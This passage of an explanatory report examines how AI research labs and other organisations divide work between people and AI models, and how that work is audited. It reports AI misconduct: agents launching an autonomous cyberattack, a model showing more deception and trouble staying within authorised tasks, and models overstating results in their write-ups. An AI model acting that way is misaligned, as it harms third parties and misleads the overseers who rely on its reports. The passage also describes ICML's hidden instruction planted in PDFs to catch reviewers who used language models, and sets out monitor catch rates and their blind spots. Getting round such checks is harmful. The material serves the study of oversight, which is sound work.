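2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the Policy A reviews for each paper's two phrases.
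4. A person read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

The ICML organisers found 795 breaches by 506 reviewers and deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. Many ICML reviewers are "reciprocal" reviewers, who review in return for the conference considering their own submission. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 reciprocal reviewers for those papers had broken the rule. The first version of the account gave the number of these reciprocal reviewers as 506, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.

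The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, where using a language model could be legitimate. The rate among Policy A reviewers must have been higher. The method also missed people. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, and a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the text. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they may have caught only the most careless cases, especially as the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

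Reviewers' main worry was false accusation, which the random phrases and human checks address well. The penalty is harder to justify. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer's breach can lead to the rejection of any paper they co-authored, "regardless of the merit of the submission", so co-authors who did nothing wrong can lose a publication. The organisers also acknowledge that the rejections disrupted reviewing, since some papers needed new reviewers at short notice. A flag proves only that a reviewer used a language model at some point, and the organisers did not judge whether the flagged reviews were bad.

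NeurIPS enforced its rule on AI-written papers with a commercial text detector, Pangram, which it ran on its 2026 position papers (papers that argue for a point of view). It decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. A detector infers AI use from the text, which is a weaker basis than a planted phrase. Cwik cites studies in which detectors missed text that AI had rewritten and classified human writing as AI's. Authors who had kept a decision record could have sent it to NeurIPS as evidence of their work.

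The health agency could use ICML's method to check the work it reserves for people. The briefing that the advisory group reads before filling in its blank column of value judgements could contain a hidden instruction telling chatbots to use certain phrases. If those phrases appeared in a member's reasons, the member would probably have used a chatbot. The agency should tell members that it runs such checks, and keep the instruction out of any copy that its permitted tools will read.

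### Who should audit, and whether AI may help

The head of the review should not run the audit, because a breach would reflect badly on that person's work. The supplier of the AI tool has a similar conflict. An internal audit office is independent of the team, but its staff may not notice that a quotation fails to support a medical judgement. The agency could pair someone from that office with a methodologist from another agency, and later lend one of its own methodologists in return.

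AI can do part of the auditing. Ordinary software is well suited to checking tens of thousands of log entries against fixed rules. A language model could read every quoted sentence across all 5,000 records, where a person can manage 300, and flag the doubtful ones for a person to check. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite allow an agent to accept or reject another agent's work if the two are independent and a researcher remains accountable. To be independent, the auditing agent should at least use a different model from the one that screened the records. It also needs its own row in the specification, read-only access, and a person who checks a random sample of the records it passed.

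### The burden and the privacy cost

Requiring detailed records of AI use can make researchers less honest about it. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (October 2026) points out that one writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Finding, sorting, redacting and anonymising them may take many hours, and some otherwise honest researchers might decide not to mention AI at all. *Back to Basics* (2026), an article on the publishing industry site The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that demanding and vague rules are already leading researchers to hide their AI use.

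This is a good argument against making every author publish every prompt, but a weaker one against keeping logs, because software can store them automatically and nobody has to tidy them unless an auditor asks. At the agency, a dozen decision records at ten minutes each would take two hours. Reading 300 sampled cases at three minutes each would take 15 hours, and interviewing seven approvers for 45 minutes each about five. The total is around three working days for a review that may last two years.

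Privacy is the harder problem. Logs can contain personal data, unpublished manuscripts and half-formed ideas that people would not have typed if they had expected colleagues to read them. Cwik recommends redacting such records or keeping them private when publishing them would do harm. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite built TRACE-OS, software that records what researchers asked an AI agent to do, what it chose, what someone checked and who accepted the result, and lets each team set how much detail to keep. They have used it on their own projects but have not yet measured whether it improves research.

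Recording approval times is also a form of staff surveillance. The agency could report the times by gate instead of by person, identify individuals only when investigating a suspected breach, and delete the times a year after the board's decision. If managers used the times to rate employees, a reviewer could leave every record open for a minute before clicking "approve", and the auditor could no longer rely on them.

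## How AI developers divide their own research between people and models

The companies that build AI models also use them for research, on a far larger scale than the health agency would. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how they divide this work between people and models, in *Research acceleration* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* respectively. Both companies sell the models they measured, so the figures deserve some suspicion, but they are still the most detailed account of what happens when researchers can give agents almost any step of their work.

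### Six phases of AI research

Epoch AI groups the sixty-odd tasks on its list into six phases. The last column shows what each phase might involve for a team that wants a model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations.

| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Work on calculations before translation |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Reward the model for each correct step, not just the answer |
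| Build | Code and datasets | Write the training program and collect problems with known answers |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, making models available | Train a small model and restart it when a machine fails |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | Work out whether the improvement is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Report to whoever chooses what goes into the next model |

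Epoch AI's list begins with a decision, which is the last step in the health agency's path. In practice the phases form a loop, because the report on one experiment informs the choice of the next. An agent that writes the report can therefore influence that choice even if a person makes it.

OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August into categories of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction".

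AI could have a large influence on planning even if planning makes up a small share of its output, because plans are short. If an agent writes 200 words recommending one experiment over another, then 20,000 words of code to run it, planning is about 1% of its output but determines which experiment the code runs. To measure this influence, OpenAI would have to count how often researchers asked for such advice and how often they followed it.

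### How much OpenAI's agents do

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours of agents running for every eight hours a person works, including subagents that other agents launch, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure measures running time, not output, so an agent that spends six hours repeating a failed test adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem.

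*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's next set of measurements, reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. A researcher who spent all eight hours supervising could once have spent two hours on each hour that an agent ran, but now only about ten minutes. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest.

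OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so agents often succeeded with a person's help. OpenAI counts any intervention, from correcting a file name to rescuing the whole approach.

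OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, separates the tasks that agents finished alone. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the Russian account and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Its rows may overlap because some are broad categories and others are single tasks.

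| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The environments in the second-to-last row probably need the closest supervision. They determine which behaviour training rewards and which faults a test can reveal, so a mistake in one can distort every later phase, as a badly framed question can at the health agency. Such mistakes can also be hard to see. TechRadar reports that work from OpenAI's agents can look finished but need substantial correction.

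Agents are also replacing some conversations between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them to improve its systems instead. This saves time, but the teams presumably also learned from those sessions which problems were common. Someone may now need to look for such patterns in the agents' logs.

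### Which decisions people keep

According to OpenAI, people still choose what its researchers work on and which ideas and findings to take further. People also decide when to scale up a system, halt work on it or release it. These decisions cover the first of Epoch AI's research phases and the most important part of the fifth.

Design is less clearly the work of people, who may still choose among the ideas but no longer supply all of them. OpenAI asked its specialists where the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the company's *Perplexity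 and Intelligence* that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

In July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responded to an autonomous cyberattack that its agents had launched on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It shut down a service that its training depended on, restored it with new restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on the model.

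OpenAI reported that in the week after people restricted work on Astra-class models, the computing power given to those models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. These percentages imply that about 25 of every 100 chips had been working on Astra-class models before the restrictions and about 10 afterwards, with most of the other 15 moving to different models.

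In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

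The Astra case is better evidence that people decide than a policy statement, because the company shelved a product it had already scheduled. But it does not show that the decision was independent of AI. Whoever made it relied on tests, and agents now do much of the work of building, running and summarising tests at OpenAI. The company could strengthen its claim that people decide by publishing, for each release, which safety tests agents wrote and who checked them.

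### How Anthropic rated its own work

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous in any area it measured.

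Anthropic produced the ratings by examining records of its staff's work, including Slack messages and other documents. The ratings can therefore miss details that the records leave out. An engineer who posts "Claude fixed the bug" may have spent an hour steering Claude, and another may never mention a task that Claude did alone.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. When Claude does the rating, it judges its own contribution and could repeat the same mistake thousands of times. People could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's answers. Publishing how often their ratings matched Claude's would be more useful to readers than a more precise percentage.

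AI's share of the work can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. For example, people might lead 100 tasks a month when cheap agents make another 35 worth doing, such as watching every training run overnight. If AI leads those 35, it leads 26% of all the tasks, but people still lead 100. Claude has very probably replaced some human work at Anthropic as well, but the headline figure doesn't separate replaced work from new work.

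The amount of output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR argues that this need not mean much more research progress. If researchers spend half their day on work other than coding, and each project needs both, even instant coding can only double the number of projects. Code beyond that probably goes into ideas that weren't worth the effort before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The extra code still needs checking, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

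### What Anthropic's monitors catch

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company checks them with two monitors. The online monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, partly to find problems that develop slowly or across several agents.

The online monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. The offline monitor sent about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today reports that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand. If that rate is right, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see one in one to two million.

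Someone who has only a handful of transcripts to read each day can study them properly and is unlikely to develop the approval fatigue that comes with hundreds of requests. The drawback of sending people so few cases is that software decides which ones they see.

The low blocking rate might mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of the harmful actions they attempt. Telling which requires knowing the monitor's catch rate. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If the internal monitor were equally good and all 21,000 blocks were justified, it would have missed about 2,600 harmful actions in August. If most of the blocks were false alarms, the number missed could be far smaller.

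Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would not settle the matter, because by the rule of three, 300 clean transcripts would still be compatible with half a million faulty ones a week. Showing that the fault rate was below one in a million would take about three million clean transcripts. Planting harmful actions, as the health agency planted errors, and counting how many the monitors catch would take much less work.

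Such monitors are also designed to catch threats, not poor research. A security monitor should not block an agent for testing the wrong hypothesis or dropping a promising one. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people oversee the direction of the research, which depends on what the supervisors of the 26% read.

OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, according to a Ukrainian news article, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. In one week of July, Anthropic gave safety work of all kinds about 6% of its AI research computing, and about 12% of the part that AI drives. It calls these estimates conservative.

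### Can AI do the parts that people keep?

Both companies have people choose the direction of their research. If people choose better than models do, quality alone justifies this division. Otherwise, the justification has to be accountability and safety.

Two outside tests suggest that people were still better than models at inventing and judging research in 2026. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

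The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This may matter more to a laboratory than the weak methods, because a manager who reads only the report could commit computing power to an idea that barely works. Epoch AI could at least compare the scored experiments with a known answer, which real research doesn't have.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern matches OpenAI's, with agents able to carry out a project long before they can be trusted to state its findings.

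Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in real research sessions with the human researcher's choice. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. At the April rate, a researcher would benefit from asking the model before choosing the next step.

These results are compatible, because choosing a next step is a small decision within a project someone has already set up, while Epoch AI's task required a new idea and many steps in a row. Anthropic says humans still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter and noticing when an approach is a dead end. But noticing a dead end is similar to choosing the next step, so that part of the advantage may already be shrinking. One OpenAI pretraining specialist was confident of knowing better than AI which ideas deserve attention,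 but had no confidence that this would last.

Pachocki expects AI's research ability to improve suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a better-trained model began to solve one after another. He thinks a similar run of advances could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027, although he notes that it relies more on experiments than mathematics does. An organisation that reserves a step for people because AI is bad at it should therefore record that reason and check whether it still holds with each new model, which is unnecessary if the step is reserved because a person must answer for the choice.

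### What outsiders have been able to check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice examined Anthropic's evidence. In its first review, METR found inadequate evidence for the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that made the answers hard to interpret, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

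METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that emerged after the model's release suggested the model could not do such research by itself. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with METR's comments. But METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

The second examination lasted about eleven weeks and included interviews and data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports its earlier objection. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of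 the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and found that staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. So AI can greatly speed up research while people still make every formal decision.

In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated a productivity gain of around 12 times from their company's newest internal model. METR called this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier poll and called for better internal measurements. Published examples of AI's contributions to research cannot replace such measurements because successes are more likely to be reported, as METR (2026) warned in July.

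Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold a training technique, but a weaker one for withholding how well people supervise the agents, because a competitor could hardly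 use that information to train a better model.

### Whether human oversight will shrink

Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that AI companies' plans require less human oversight, whatever they say about its importance. Piper points out that people don't have enough attention to monitor as many agents as the companies hope to run. People would be left reading AI-written reports about experiments that AI chose, and each new report would arrive before they had finished the last.

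OpenAI's running times support this argument's point about attention. Human time per agent-hour fell twelvefold, from two hours to ten minutes, while the company was tightening its safeguards. Epoch AI's finding about overstated write-ups suggests that people who read only the reports could be misled. Piper's forecast still goes beyond the evidence, because people may supervise well by concentrating on a few large decisions, as they do in other big organisations.

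The companies deny that they want to remove people from research. OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, and says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Its November report adds that publishing these measurements does not mean it intends to automate its research fully. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

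These replies address companies' intentions, but Piper's stronger point is that a company can sincerely want people in charge and still run more agents than those people have time to follow. The outside evaluators will face the same shortage of time unless they test the monitors instead of trying to read the transcripts.

Pachocki writes that developers should obviously avoid full automation without human oversight, but he expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models improve, and doubts that safety research will keep up with the fastest possible progress. He proposes that developers agree on a limit on their models' capabilities and exceed it only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each company currently calculates perplexity on its own data,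 so the companies would first have to agree on a common test.
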